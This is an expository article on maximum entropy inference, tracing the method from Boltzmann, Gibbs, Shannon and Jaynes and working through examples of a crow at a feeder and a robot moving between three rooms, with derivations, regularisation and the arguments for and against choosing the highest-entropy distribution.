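# Maximum entropy inference: modelling an agent's behaviour without assuming goals

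## The problem, the basic terms and the origin in statistical physics

Maximum entropy inference assigns probabilities to the possible states of a system when an observer knows only a few averages of what the system does. Many sets of probabilities agree with the same averages, and the method picks the one that is most spread-out in an exact mathematical sense. Physicists worked out the mathematics in the nineteenth century to describe gases, and since 1957 researchers have also applied it outside physics, to animals, people and machines. For an agent, meaning anything that acts, the method describes what the agent tends to do without assuming what it wants, or that it wants anything.

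A crow visits a feeding tray. At the start of each hour, an automatic feeder tops the tray up to seven nuts, and its counter shows only the total number of nuts dispensed. After a thousand refills the total is a thousand, so the crow has taken an average of one nut an hour. This average doesn't determine how likely the crow is to take three nuts in a given hour. The crow might take exactly one nut every hour, or it might take all seven in one hour out of seven and none in the other six. Both habits give the same average, and so do infinitely many others.

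Some terms make the problem precise. A *state* is one complete configuration of the observed system, at the level of detail the modeller has chosen. If the modeller cares only about the number of nuts taken in an hour, the crow has eight states, from zero to seven. A *distribution* gives each state a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. A *constraint* is a measured or known average that the distribution must reproduce, here one nut an hour. *Entropy* measures how uncertain the distribution leaves an observer about the state. It is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability:

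$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\,\ln p(x)$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A crow that takes exactly one nut every hour has an entropy of zero, because its behaviour is certain. The all-or-nothing crow has an entropy of 0.41 nats. Eight equally probable states would give the maximum for eight states, ln 8 or about 2.08 nats, but they would average 3.5 nuts an hour, whereas the counter shows an average of one. Among the distributions that do average one nut, the highest entropy is about 1.38 nats. That distribution has probabilities of 0.49 for no nuts, 0.25 for one, 0.13 for two and 0.065 for three, each about half the one before. The method therefore gives a probability of roughly one in fifteen that the crow takes three nuts in a given hour.

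Richer descriptions of agents also use policies and reward functions. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, the crow takes a nut with probability 0.8 when the tray is full and no cat is near. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action, which the modeller interprets as what the agent is trying to obtain. The calculation for the crow used neither, only one average and a list of eight possibilities. The same numbers appear in an 1877 paper about gas molecules.

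### Boltzmann's counting

The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann wanted to explain the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of an isolated body (then defined through heat and temperature) never decreases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boltzmann's Work in Statistical Physics*, he believed in 1866 that he could prove the law from mechanics in full generality. Thirty years later, having added counting to his mechanical arguments, he held that mechanics alone could never prove it.

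Boltzmann compared the behaviour of a gas to Lotto. The draw 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 is as improbable as any other particular set of five numbers, and it looks remarkable only because so few draws look like it. A gas ends up evenly spread because the even arrangements vastly outnumber the uneven ones. He therefore took the probability of a large-scale condition to be proportional to the number of microscopic states that realise it. Thermal equilibrium is the condition that the most microscopic states realise.

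He showed how this works on a toy gas in the 1877 paper, which Sharp and Matschinsky translated into English in *Translation of Ludwig Boltzmann’s Paper* (2015). Seven molecules share seven units of energy, and each molecule may hold any whole number of units from zero to seven. A state of this gas, which Boltzmann called a complexion, lists the energy of every molecule. For example, the first has two units, the second has none, and so on. There are 1,716 such states. Someone who cannot tell the molecules apart sees only a tally of how many molecules have each amount of energy. There are just 15 tallies, and some can be produced by many more states than others. Only one state gives every molecule one unit, and seven states give all the energy to one molecule, but 420 states, about a quarter of the total, produce the tally with three molecules at zero, two at one unit, one at two units and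 one at three.

Boltzmann also described a procedure that produces these proportions by chance. An urn holds slips of paper numbered from zero to seven, with equally many of each number. Someone draws seven slips, writes down the numbers, puts the slips back, and repeats this a very large number of times, then discards every set of seven that does not add up to seven. Among the remaining sets, each state turns up equally often, so each tally turns up in proportion to its count. The procedure does not involve collisions or forces. It treats all the possibilities alike and discards those that contradict the known total.

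For a gas of $n$ molecules, with $w_0$ of them at zero energy, $w_1$ at one unit and so on, the number of states behind a tally is

$$P = \frac{n!}{w_0!\;w_1!\;w_2!\cdots}$$

Finding the largest $P$ is easier after taking its logarithm. For large numbers $\ln w!$ is close to $w\ln w - w$, and substituting this gives

$$\ln P \approx -n\sum_k \frac{w_k}{n}\,\ln\frac{w_k}{n}$$

The right-hand side is $n$ times the entropy of the fractions $w_k/n$. For a large gas, the tally with the most states is therefore the one whose distribution has the highest entropy. Boltzmann held the number of molecules and the total energy fixed and found that, at the maximum, the number of molecules at each energy level is the same multiple of the number at the level below, so $w_1/w_0 = w_2/w_1 = w_3/w_2$, and so on. This is an exponential distribution, in which each extra unit of energy multiplies the probability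 by the same factor.

For the toy gas the factor is 0.509, and the calculated numbers of molecules are 3.45 at zero, 1.76 at one unit, 0.89 at two, 0.46 at three, and fewer still at each higher level. Even with only seven molecules, these figures are very close to the winning tally of three, two, one and one, and only the 0.46 would round to the wrong whole number, zero instead of one. Dividing the calculated numbers by seven gives the crow's probabilities.

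Boltzmann then showed that the logarithm of the largest count equals the entropy Rudolf Clausius had already defined for heat, apart from a constant factor and an additive constant. Boltzmann's tombstone gives the relation as $S = k \log W$. He never wrote it in that form, but Max Planck later did, with an added constant.

Choosing the starting possibilities takes more care when energy varies continuously than it does in the toy gas. Boltzmann first put equally many slips in the urn for equal ranges of energy, which gives the correct distribution for elastic discs moving in a plane but the wrong one for spheres moving in space. For spheres, he had to put in equally many slips for equal small ranges of the three velocity components. The maximisation was the same in both cases, and the answers differed because the starting possibilities differed. In later terms, the two urns have different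 *reference distributions*, meaning the distributions the method yields when there is no constraint. In many applications the reference distribution is uniform.

### A small part of a large system

A second derivation of the exponential explains why physicists meet this distribution so often. Shalizi's *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006) gives the derivation for any number of conserved quantities, but energy alone is enough to show how it works.

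Start with a large isolated body whose total energy $E$ is fixed, and treat all its states as equally probable. Mark off a very small part and regard everything else as its environment. Now ask for the probability that the small part is in one particular state $x$, with energy $\varepsilon(x)$. Since the total is fixed, the environment must hold the remaining $E - \varepsilon(x)$. The state $x$ of the small part therefore occurs together with every environment state of that energy, and its probability is proportional to how many of those there are. Write $S(U)$ for the logarithm of the number of environment states with energy $U$. The relative probability of two states of the small part is then

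$$\frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)} = e^{\,S(E-\varepsilon_1)\,-\,S(E-\varepsilon_2)}$$

Up to this point the argument is exact. The approximation comes from the difference in size. Both $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are tiny beside $E$, so over the range that matters the curve $S$ is nearly a straight line, and one can replace it by its first-order expansion:

$$S(E-\varepsilon) \approx S(E) - \lambda\,\varepsilon, \qquad \lambda = \frac{dS}{dU}\ \text{at}\ U=E$$

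The term $S(E)$ cancels in the ratio, which leaves

$$\frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)} \approx e^{-\lambda(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p(x)\propto e^{-\lambda\,\varepsilon(x)}$$

Each unit of energy that the small part takes leaves the environment with one unit less, and this divides the number of environment states by about the same factor each time. In suitable units, $\lambda$ is the inverse temperature. The same steps work for any quantity that adds up across the parts of a body. Volume leads to pressure, and the number of molecules leads to the chemical potential.

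Boltzmann's toy gas makes it possible to see how much the size of the environment matters. Let the small part be one molecule and the environment all the others, and count exactly, with no approximation:

| Units of energy held by one molecule | Probability when 7 molecules share 7 units | Probability when 700 molecules share 700 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.462 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.147 | 0.125 |
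| 3 | 0.073 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.016 |

With 699 other molecules, the probability almost exactly halves at each step up in energy. With only six others, the ratio from one level to the next falls from 0.58 at the bottom of the energy scale to 0.17 at the top, because a molecule that takes five or six units leaves very little energy for the rest. Shalizi warns that, in general, the approximation is rather loose unless the small part is very small, because the expansion is inside an exponential.

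In this derivation, the environment fixes $\lambda$, which determines the average energy of the small part. An observer who instead starts with a known average needs an argument that derives the distribution from it.

### Gibbs and the average energy

The American physicist J. Willard Gibbs supplied what that observer needs in *Elementary Principles in Statistical Mechanics* (Gibbs, 1902). He replaced the single body with an *ensemble*, a large number of imagined bodies of the same kind that differ in the positions and velocities of their parts, and asked how they are distributed over the possible states. He gave most of his attention to the ensemble in which the logarithm of the probability is a linear function of the energy, which he called canonical. This distribution has the same exponential form as before, but it now describes the whole body, whose energy varies from member to member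 while the average over the ensemble stays fixed.

He then proved that, of all distributions with a given average energy, the canonical one has the highest entropy. (His own wording has the sign reversed: he worked with the average logarithm of the probability and showed that it is lowest.) The proof is short. Let $p$ be the canonical distribution, with $\ln p(x) = a - \lambda\varepsilon(x)$, and let $q$ be any other distribution with the same average energy. Because $\ln p$ depends on the state only through the energy, and linearly, its average is the same under $q$ as under $p$. The difference between the two entropies therefore reduces to

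$$H(p)-H(q) = \sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Now write $u$ for $\ln(q/p)$, so that $q = p\,e^{u}$. Both distributions add up to one, which means that the sum of $p\,(1-e^{u})$ is zero, and adding zero changes nothing:

$$H(p)-H(q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\bigl(u\,e^{u} + 1 - e^{u}\bigr)$$

The bracket is zero when $u$ is zero and positive otherwise, so $p$ has higher entropy than $q$ unless the two distributions are the same.

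The proof uses only the facts that energy has a value in each state and that its average is known, so it also works for other functions of the state with known averages. A few pages later, Gibbs stated the theorem for any set of such functions, and omitted the proof because it involves no new principle. His 1902 book therefore already contains the general method, with one multiplier such as $\lambda$ for each known average.

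Gibbs introduces the canonical ensemble in the fourth chapter of his book, where he recommends it for its importance in the theory of equilibrium, and gives the entropy theorem seven chapters later as one of its properties. Shalizi instead describes Gibbs as fixing the average energy, maximising the entropy and so arriving at the exponential, which is how physicists now teach it. Gibbs also had a physical reason for his choice. An experimenter gives a body a certain temperature by putting it in a bath, and Gibbs showed that as the bath grows without limit, the ensemble that represents the body approaches the canonical form. This is the same result as the one about small parts of large systems. He also showed that for a body with as many molecules as those on a laboratory bench, the spread of energies in a canonical ensemble is far too small to notice, so it makes no practical difference whether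 one fixes the average energy or the exact value.

In the preface to his book, Gibbs describes the laws of thermodynamics as the laws of mechanics as they appear to observers whose perception is too coarse to register single particles. Later he remarks that when only a body's temperature is known, its state is incompletely defined, and an ensemble represents it better than any single state could. But he drew no general rule of reasoning from this, and he still justified the canonical ensemble by appeal to a heat bath.

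### Shannon's formula

The entropy formula appeared again in 1948, this time outside physics. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, was studying the transmission of messages and wanted to measure how uncertain a receiver is about what comes next. He required the measure to satisfy three conditions. It should vary continuously with the probabilities. When all outcomes are equally likely, it should increase with the number of outcomes. Splitting one choice into two successive choices should leave the total uncertainty unchanged, with the second choice's uncertainty weighted by the probability that it arises.

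The last condition does most of the work. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One can settle the matter in a single draw, or first toss a fair coin between the first outcome and the other two and then, in the half of cases where it is still necessary, choose between those two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The uncertainty has to come out equal either way:

$$H\!\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\tfrac16\right) = H\!\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12\,H\!\left(\tfrac23,\tfrac13\right)$$

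In nats both sides come to 1.01. Shannon proved that only positive multiples of $-\sum p\ln p$ meet all three conditions. He recognised the expression from statistical mechanics. He played down the theorem as a way to make the definition plausible, and expected the real justification to come from the definition's uses.

The connection with physics goes back further than the matching formulas suggest. In *Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon and Weaver (1949) credit the mathematician John von Neumann with tracing it to Boltzmann's 1894 remark that entropy is related to "missing information", because it depends on how many alternatives remain open to a system after an observer has recorded everything visible from outside.

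Shannon's main example was a human activity, writing in English. He treated English text as the output of a source that emits letters with certain probabilities, and estimated that the structure of the language determines about half of what anyone writes, leaving the writer free to choose the rest. This estimate requires only the statistics of letters and words, and no assumptions about what the writer means or hopes to achieve.

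### Jaynes reverses the explanation

Edwin Jaynes was a graduate student of statistical mechanics when he came upon Shannon's work in the Princeton University library. According to Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, Jaynes thought it the most important piece of science since the Dirac equation, but many physicists of the time had a low opinion of information theory because it had brought them no new results. Shannon himself was uneasy about its spread into other fields and in 1956 published a short piece urging moderation. Jaynes nonetheless applied it to statistical mechanics in a paper published in 1957. Jaynes (1989) recalled in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics I* that the paper began in 1951 as a private communication to the physicist George Uhlenbeck, whose support he hoped to win.

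Boltzmann and Gibbs derived the exponential distribution from physical assumptions about the states of matter, or about a body in contact with a heat bath, and maximum entropy was one of its features. Jaynes started from maximum entropy instead. He considered someone who must assign probabilities knowing only certain averages. Shannon's entropy measures the uncertainty in any assignment, and an assignment with less uncertainty than the averages permit would contain information that the person does not have. The reasonable choice is therefore the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the averages. Williamson's *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?* (2024) calls it "maximally non-committal" about whatever the evidence leaves undetermined. If the possibilities are the states of a gas and only its average energy is known, this rule gives Gibbs's canonical distribution.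 Statistical mechanics thus becomes one application of a general method for reasoning from incomplete information.

Jaynes argued that physicists only have to list the possible states correctly and work out their properties, and that the rest is statistical inference, which needs no further physical hypotheses. He was thinking mainly of ergodicity, the assumption that a system left to itself eventually passes through all the states its energy allows. Earlier theorists had used it to justify treating those states as equally probable. Jaynes also maintained that the probabilities are the best estimates anyone could have made from the available information, whether or not experiments confirm them. Shalizi and other critics dispute that the maximum entropy rule has this kind of authority.

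Jaynes's argument changed what the probabilities describe. For Boltzmann, "this molecule has three units of energy with probability 0.065" is a statement about gases, and if careful measurement gave 0.2, something in his account of gases would be false. For Jaynes, it is a statement about what an observer may conclude from knowing the average energy. If measurement gave 0.2, the observer would conclude that the average was not enough and that some other constraint, missing from the calculation, affects the molecules' behaviour.

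Jaynes's version can be applied outside physics because it requires only a list of states and a measured average, which an observer can have for a bird, a shopper or a computer program as easily as for a gas. The derivation for a small part of a large system requires that the part exchange something with its surroundings, that the total amount stay fixed, and that the surroundings be so large that the exchange hardly affects them. A crow at a feeding tray has no such reservoir of nuts to exchange with, so this derivation gives no reason to expect an exponential distribution of nuts per hour.

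The list of states is the harder of the two to find. Boltzmann could tell that his first urn was wrong for spheres because physicists already knew how the velocities in a gas are distributed. The crow's observer starts without such a check. Suppose the observer decides that a state should record, for each of the sixty minutes in an hour, whether the crow took a nut. The known average is still one nut an hour. In the highest-entropy distribution over this much longer list of states, the minutes are independent and each has a one-in-sixty chance of a nut, and the limit of seven nuts makes almost no difference. The probability of an hour with no nuts taken is now about 0.36, compared with 0.49 for the eight-state list.

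## Turning measured averages into a distribution over states

The crow's observer got two different answers, 0.49 and 0.36, because the two lists of states divide up the same hour differently. The eight-state list counts each total once, but only one minute-by-minute record contains no nuts, while 60 contain one nut and 1,770 contain two. If the observer keeps the short list but chooses a reference distribution that weights each total by the number of records with that total, the eight-state calculation also gives 0.36. The LessWrong essay *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* gives the simpler example of someone who records only whether a die came up six. That person has two states, and a uniform distribution over them would make the probability of a six one half.

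The full method starts from a list of states $x$, a reference distribution $q(x)$, and one or more functions $f_k(x)$ whose averages $F_k$ the observer knows. Each function can be any rule that assigns a number to each state, such as a distance or a count.

### Three rooms and one average

A robot moves between three rooms, which are 0, 1 and 2 metres from its charger. An observer knows only that the robot's average distance from the charger is 0.6 metres, and has no other reason to favour one room over another.

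Let $t$ be the probability that the robot is in the two-metre room. To get the average right, the one-metre room must have probability $0.6-2t$, which leaves $0.4+t$ for the charger room. So $t$ can be anything from 0 to 0.3, and the probability of finding the robot at its charger can be anything from 0.4 to 0.7. As $t$ increases, the entropy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \ln\frac{p(1)^2}{p(0)\,p(2)}$$

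This is zero when $p(1)^2 = p(0)\,p(2)$, so each probability is the same multiple, $r$, of the one before. The three probabilities are therefore proportional to 1, $r$ and $r^2$. An average of 0.6 requires $1.4r^2 + 0.4r = 0.6$, which gives $r = 0.527$. Dividing 1, $r$ and $r^2$ by their sum gives probabilities of 0.554 for the charger room, 0.292 for the one-metre room and 0.154 for the two-metre room.

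This distribution has an entropy of 0.975 nats. The distributions at the two ends of the permitted range have entropies of 0.673 and 0.611 nats. The uniform distribution has a higher entropy, 1.099 nats, but it would give the robot an average distance of one metre, which does not match the measured average.

### The general solution

With thousands of states and dozens of averages, nobody can eliminate the unknowns by hand like this. The general problem is to maximise the entropy relative to $q$,

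$$H(p\,|\,q) = -\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

subject to

$$\sum_x p(x) = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_x p(x)\,f_k(x) = F_k \ \text{ for every } k$$

Relative entropy is zero when $p$ equals $q$ and negative otherwise, so maximising it gives the distribution closest to $q$ that matches the measured averages. If $q$ is uniform over $N$ states, relative entropy equals ordinary entropy minus $\ln N$, so the same distribution maximises both.

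Lagrange's method turns this into a problem without constraints. For each constraint, one subtracts a term consisting of an unknown number, the multiplier, times the amount by which $p$ violates the constraint:

$$L = -\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} - \alpha\Bigl(\sum_x p(x) - 1\Bigr) - \sum_k \lambda_k\Bigl(\sum_x p(x)f_k(x) - F_k\Bigr)$$

At the maximum, a small change in any single probability leaves $L$ unchanged to first order. Differentiating with respect to $p(x)$ gives

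$$-\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} - 1 - \alpha - \sum_k\lambda_k f_k(x) = 0$$

Solving for $p(x)$ gives $q(x)$ times an exponential, times the constant $e^{-1-\alpha}$. Since the probabilities must add up to one, that constant has to be one over the sum of everything else. The result is

$$p(x) = \frac{q(x)\,e^{-\sum_k \lambda_k f_k(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x q(x)\,e^{-\sum_k \lambda_k f_k(x)}$$

As the multipliers vary, this formula produces a set of distributions called an *exponential family*. For each distribution in the family, $\ln p(x)$ equals $\ln q(x)$ plus a constant and a weighted sum of the chosen functions. The robot example has one function, the distance, and its multiplier is $\lambda = -\ln 0.527 = 0.640$.

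Setting a derivative to zero finds a flat point, which might not be the maximum. Gibbs's proof, with $\ln(p/q)$ in place of $\ln p$, shows that every other distribution with the same averages has a lower relative entropy. So if multipliers exist that reproduce the averages, the formula gives the only solution.

### The normaliser and the search for the multipliers

The normaliser $Z$, which physicists call the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. A uniform $q$ cancels, so we can leave it out, which gives $Z = 1 + 0.527 + 0.278 = 1.805$ for the robot.

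$Z$ has a second use. Differentiating $\ln Z$ with respect to $\lambda_k$ gives minus the average of $f_k$ under the current distribution. Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, accordingly write the equations for the multipliers as $F_k = -\partial \ln Z/\partial\lambda_k$. These equations rarely have a solution in closed form. Instead, one can minimise the function

$$G(\lambda) = \ln Z(\lambda) + \sum_k\lambda_k F_k$$

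The slope of $G$ in the direction of $\lambda_k$ is the measured average minus the predicted one, so a step downhill changes $\lambda_k$ in proportion to predicted minus measured. For example, if the model puts the robot too far from its charger, the multiplier on distance goes up. *Geometry of maximum-entropy proofs* (Porta Mana, 2017) explains that the second derivatives of $G$ are the variances and covariances of the functions $f_k$. Variances cannot be negative, so $G$ is convex, meaning it curves upwards, and a downhill search cannot get stuck in a minimum that is not the lowest. The search is also smaller, because $G$ has one unknown per constraint and the original problem had one per state.

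For the robot, Newton's method starts at $\lambda = 0$, which gives the uniform distribution. The predicted average is 1.0 metre, 0.4 too high. The method divides this error by the variance of the distance, 0.667, and moves $\lambda$ to 0.600, which lowers the predicted average to 0.622. The next two steps give $\lambda = 0.6397$ and then 0.6402, which is correct to four decimal places.

At its minimum, $G$ equals the maximum relative entropy, or the ordinary entropy if a uniform $q$ was left out. For the robot, the two terms are 0.591 and 0.384, which add up to 0.975 nats. The multiplier $\lambda$ is also the rate at which the maximum entropy rises with the average distance. Increasing the average from 0.6 to 0.7 metres raises the maximum entropy from 0.975 to 1.030 nats. This increase of 0.055 is slightly less than $0.640\times0.1=0.064$ because $\lambda$ falls as the average distance increases.

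More than one set of multipliers can give the same distribution. *On the existence and characterization of the maxent distribution* notes that the multipliers need not be unique if the functions are linearly dependent. For example, if the observer enters the robot's average distance in both metres and feet, many pairs of multipliers give the same three probabilities, so neither multiplier is meaningful on its own.

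In large problems, $Z$ takes the most computation because it is a sum over every state. A system of 100 switches has about $10^{30}$ states, so researchers usually estimate the predicted averages from random samples. The calculation is manageable when they can list the states. *Efficient first-order algorithms for large-scale, non-smooth maximum entropy models* (Langlois, Buch and Darbon, 2024) presents methods in which the computation per step grows only as the number of states times the number of functions. When used to estimate where wildfires occur in the western United States, these methods ran at least ten times faster than the existing ones they were compared with.

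### The same answer from maximum likelihood

A statistician might approach the robot from the other direction, by assuming that its distribution belongs to the exponential family and choosing the multipliers that make the observed data most probable. This is *maximum likelihood*. Suppose the observations are $x_1,\dots,x_n$. The average log-probability that a member of the family assigns to them is

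$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ln p(x_i) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ln q(x_i) - \Bigl(\ln Z(\lambda) + \sum_k\lambda_k\bar f_k\Bigr)$$

where $\bar f_k$ is the average of $f_k$ in the sample. The first term on the right does not depend on the multipliers, and the bracket is $G$ with the sample averages as the constraints. Maximising the likelihood and minimising $G$ are therefore the same calculation.

Maximum entropy and maximum likelihood still start from different assumptions. *Fast and scalable likelihood maximization for Exponential Random Graph Models* (2021), a paper on models of networks, uses maximum entropy to determine the form of the distribution and maximum likelihood to determine its numerical values. Someone who uses only likelihood has to justify the exponential form in some other way.

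The fit also uses only the averages from the data. For example, 100 sightings of the robot with a total distance of 60 metres could be 40 at the charger and 60 in the one-metre room, or 70 at the charger and 30 in the two-metre room. Both records give $\lambda = 0.640$ and probabilities of 0.554, 0.292 and 0.154, which match neither record well. The maximum likelihood fit is only the best one within this family, so it can still describe the data poorly.

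### No constraint, full knowledge and contradiction

If there are no constraints, there are no multipliers, and the formula returns $q$. A constraint can also be redundant. The uniform distribution already gives an average distance of one metre, so a measured average of one metre gives a multiplier of zero and changes nothing. If the measured average is above one metre, the multiplier is negative and the more distant rooms become more probable.

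| Average distance (m) | Charger room | 1 m room | 2 m room | Multiplier | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unknown, or 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 1.099 |
| 1.4 | 0.154 | 0.292 | 0.554 | −0.640 | 0.975 |
| 0.6 | 0.554 | 0.292 | 0.154 | 0.640 | 0.975 |
| 0.1 | 0.908 | 0.084 | 0.008 | 2.376 | 0.334 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 4.615 | 0.056 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 0 |

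An average of exactly zero is possible only if the robot never leaves its charger. The exponential formula gives every state a probability above zero, so it reaches this case only in the limit of an infinite multiplier. *Stability of Maximum-Entropy Inference in Finite Dimensions* (Tian, 2025) proves that finite multipliers exist whenever the averages are inside the range of possible values. It also proves that when the averages are on the edge of that range, exactly one distribution still has the highest entropy, though it may give some states zero probability. The proof is for quantum states, which include ordinary probability distributions as a special case.

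A definite fact can also be written as a constraint on an average. For "the robot is not at its charger", $f$ is one in the other two rooms and zero at the charger, and its average must be one. As the LessWrong essay shows for a similar case, the multiplier becomes infinite, the excluded state gets probability zero, and the remaining states keep their relative weights from $q$. Conditioning $q$ on the fact with Bayes' rule gives the same distribution.

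Measured averages can also determine the whole distribution while leaving the robot's state uncertain. Suppose the observer learns that the robot's average squared distance is 1.0 square metre. Only one distribution, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, matches both this and the average distance, so the observer doesn't need to maximize entropy to choose one. In general, a system with $N$ states needs $N-1$ independent averages to determine its distribution.

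Contradictory constraints have no solution. For example, no distribution over these rooms averages 2.5 metres. If someone tries to fit that average, $G$ has no minimum and the multiplier diverges to minus infinity. Two averages can also conflict even if each is possible alone. A robot at its charger 80% of the time can average at most 0.4 metres, so it cannot average 0.6. Measured averages can easily conflict like this if they come from different days or instruments.

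### Averages from a finite sample

So far we have treated the average of 0.6 metres as exact. If it comes from 100 independent sightings, its standard error is about 0.074 metres, so the long-run average could reasonably be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.75 metres. The probability of finding the robot at its charger would then be between 0.65, for the lowest average, and 0.47, for the highest. Sightings a few seconds apart are not independent, so 100 of them would leave more uncertainty.

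Setting the expected value equal to the sample average is an extra assumption, and Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, finds Jaynes's argument for it unsatisfactory. Foley and Scharfenaker (2024), in *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, distinguish a known average, which restricts which distributions are worth considering, from a sample, which makes some of those distributions more likely than others.

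Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, calculates what difference this makes. He keeps the exponential form, treats the multiplier as unknown, and gives it a prior distribution $\pi(\lambda)$, which describes what the observer thinks about it before seeing the data. The most probable multiplier is then the one for which

$$\text{predicted average} = \text{sample average} - \frac1n\,\frac{d\ln\pi(\lambda)}{d\lambda}$$

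The correction shrinks as the number of observations $n$ grows. Suppose the observer has seen the robot only ten times and the prior is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, so the correction is $+\lambda/10$. Solving the equation gives a multiplier of 0.544 instead of 0.640 and a predicted average of 0.654 metres, with probabilities of 0.521, 0.303 and 0.176. With so few observations, the correction moves the probabilities back towards the uniform distribution.

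Overfitting gets worse as the number of constraints grows. Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007) encountered it in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization* when they estimated where bird species live from recorded sightings, often a hundred or fewer per species. Their states were the cells of a map, and their functions came from environmental variables such as temperature and rainfall. With enough functions, exact constraints would confine a species to the conditions in which someone had already seen it. Similarly, if five sightings of the robot all miss the two-metre room, an exact constraint on how often the robot is there gives that room a probability of zero.

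Dudík and colleagues analyse two ways to loosen the constraints. One, called slack, only requires the predicted average to be within some distance $\beta$ of the measured one. With $\beta = 0.074$, the robot's average may be from 0.526 to 0.674 metres, and the entropy is highest at 0.674, the end nearer the uniform distribution's average. The probabilities are then 0.510, 0.306 and 0.184. If $\beta$ were 0.4 or more, the uniform distribution would satisfy the constraint and the multiplier would be zero. Slack therefore removes weak constraints altogether, which helps when there are thousands of them.

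The other way is to subtract a penalty from the entropy, equal to the squared error in the average divided by $2\alpha$. At the solution, the predicted average minus the measured average equals $\alpha\lambda$. This has the same form as Caticha's correction with a normal prior, and $\alpha = 0.1$ reproduces the ten-sighting answer exactly. Slack adds $\beta|\lambda|$ to $G$, and the squared penalty adds $\alpha\lambda^2/2$. Statisticians add the same terms to a likelihood to keep parameters small, so the equivalence with maximum likelihood carries over.

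Dudík and colleagues also prove that, with slack, the fitted distribution has a high probability of predicting new observations almost as well as the best member of the exponential family. The shortfall decreases with the square root of the number of observations and increases only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of functions, so the model can include very many functions. But the guarantee compares the fit only with other members of the family, so it doesn't help if the family describes the birds badly.

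A squared penalty also gives the problem a solution when errors in the measured averages make them impossible to match exactly. *Maximum Entropy Model Correction in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses one for this reason, and sets its weight according to how accurate the averages are. Suppose a badly calibrated sensor puts the robot's average distance at 2.1 metres, which is impossible. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the method returns a distribution that averages 1.88 metres, but someone still has to notice that the sensor is broken.

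### What the three probabilities mean

The probability of 0.554 for the charger room depends on the list of rooms, the uniform reference distribution and the choice of average. If two rooms were one metre from the charger, and the observer treated them as a single state with twice the reference weight, the same average of 0.6 metres would give probabilities of 0.49 for the charger room, 0.42 for the combined state and 0.09 for the remaining room. In the original three-room case, if the observer knew only that the robot spends 0.554 of its time at the charger, the method would divide the rest evenly, giving each of the other two rooms 0.223.

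Given those choices, the distribution assumes as little as possible beyond the known average, but its probabilities can still be wrong. Caticha points out that even when the expected value is known, the predictions are reliable only if the constraints include everything relevant to the question, and an observer can't determine from the mathematics whether they do. The observer can find out from a log of the robot's rooms, which might show, for example, that the robot is never in the one-metre room.

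The multiplier of 0.640 means only that each extra metre from the charger multiplies the probability by 0.527. It doesn't measure how strongly the robot is attracted to its charger, because a weak battery, a door that is usually shut, a cleaning schedule or a program that rewards the robot for staying close could each produce the same average. The multiplier also depends on which constraints the observer uses. Adding the average squared distance of 1.0 as a second constraint raises the multiplier on distance from 0.640 to 1.648 and gives the squared distance a multiplier of −0.549, although the robot's behaviour hasn't changed.

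The three probabilities also leave out the order of events. A robot that changes rooms every minute and one that changes rooms once a week can have the same distribution.

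## Why choose the distribution with the highest entropy

An average distance of 0.6 metres allows any probability from 0.4 to 0.7 that the robot is at its charger, and maximum entropy inference picks 0.554. The calculation does not show why that number is preferable to 0.45 or 0.65. Supporters of the method have offered four main arguments for its choice. These rest on different premises, so an objection that refutes one may not refute the others.

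### Fewest assumptions

Jaynes's own argument assumes that probabilities should reflect only what an observer knows, and that Shannon's entropy correctly measures the uncertainty that remains. Someone who gives the three rooms probabilities of 0.65, 0.10 and 0.25 matches the average of 0.6 metres, but the entropy is 0.857 nats, below the maximum of 0.975. That person has removed 0.118 nats of uncertainty without any measurement to justify it. *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (Jaynes, 1957) therefore describes the highest-entropy distribution as the least biased estimate that the information allows. The mathematician V. E. Beneš, who used the method on traffic networks, described it more modestly as "a reasonable and systematic way of throwing up our hands".

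However, the answer depends on the list of states, as it did for the crow. Suppose the observer's floor plan shows the two-metre room as two rooms, because of a painted line that the robot ignores. The average is still 0.6 metres, but there are now four states, and the method gives probabilities of 0.584 for the charger room, 0.232 for the one-metre room and 0.092 for each half of the divided room. Counting the divided room as two states has raised the charger room's probability from 0.554 to 0.584.

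The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld raised objections of this kind in 1979 and 1987. Shalizi's *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* credits him with showing that the method has the same problems as the old principle of insufficient reason, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities that an observer has no reason to tell apart. The method is identical to that principle when there are no constraints and the reference distribution is uniform.

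A defender can reply that the reference distribution should correct for the division of the room. If each half of the divided room gets half the reference weight, the charger probability returns to 0.554. Grünwald's *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You Are Looking Through* (2013) defines the method to require a chosen measure over the states as well as the constraints. Two observers with different floor plans can then get the same probabilities, provided they agree on the weights.

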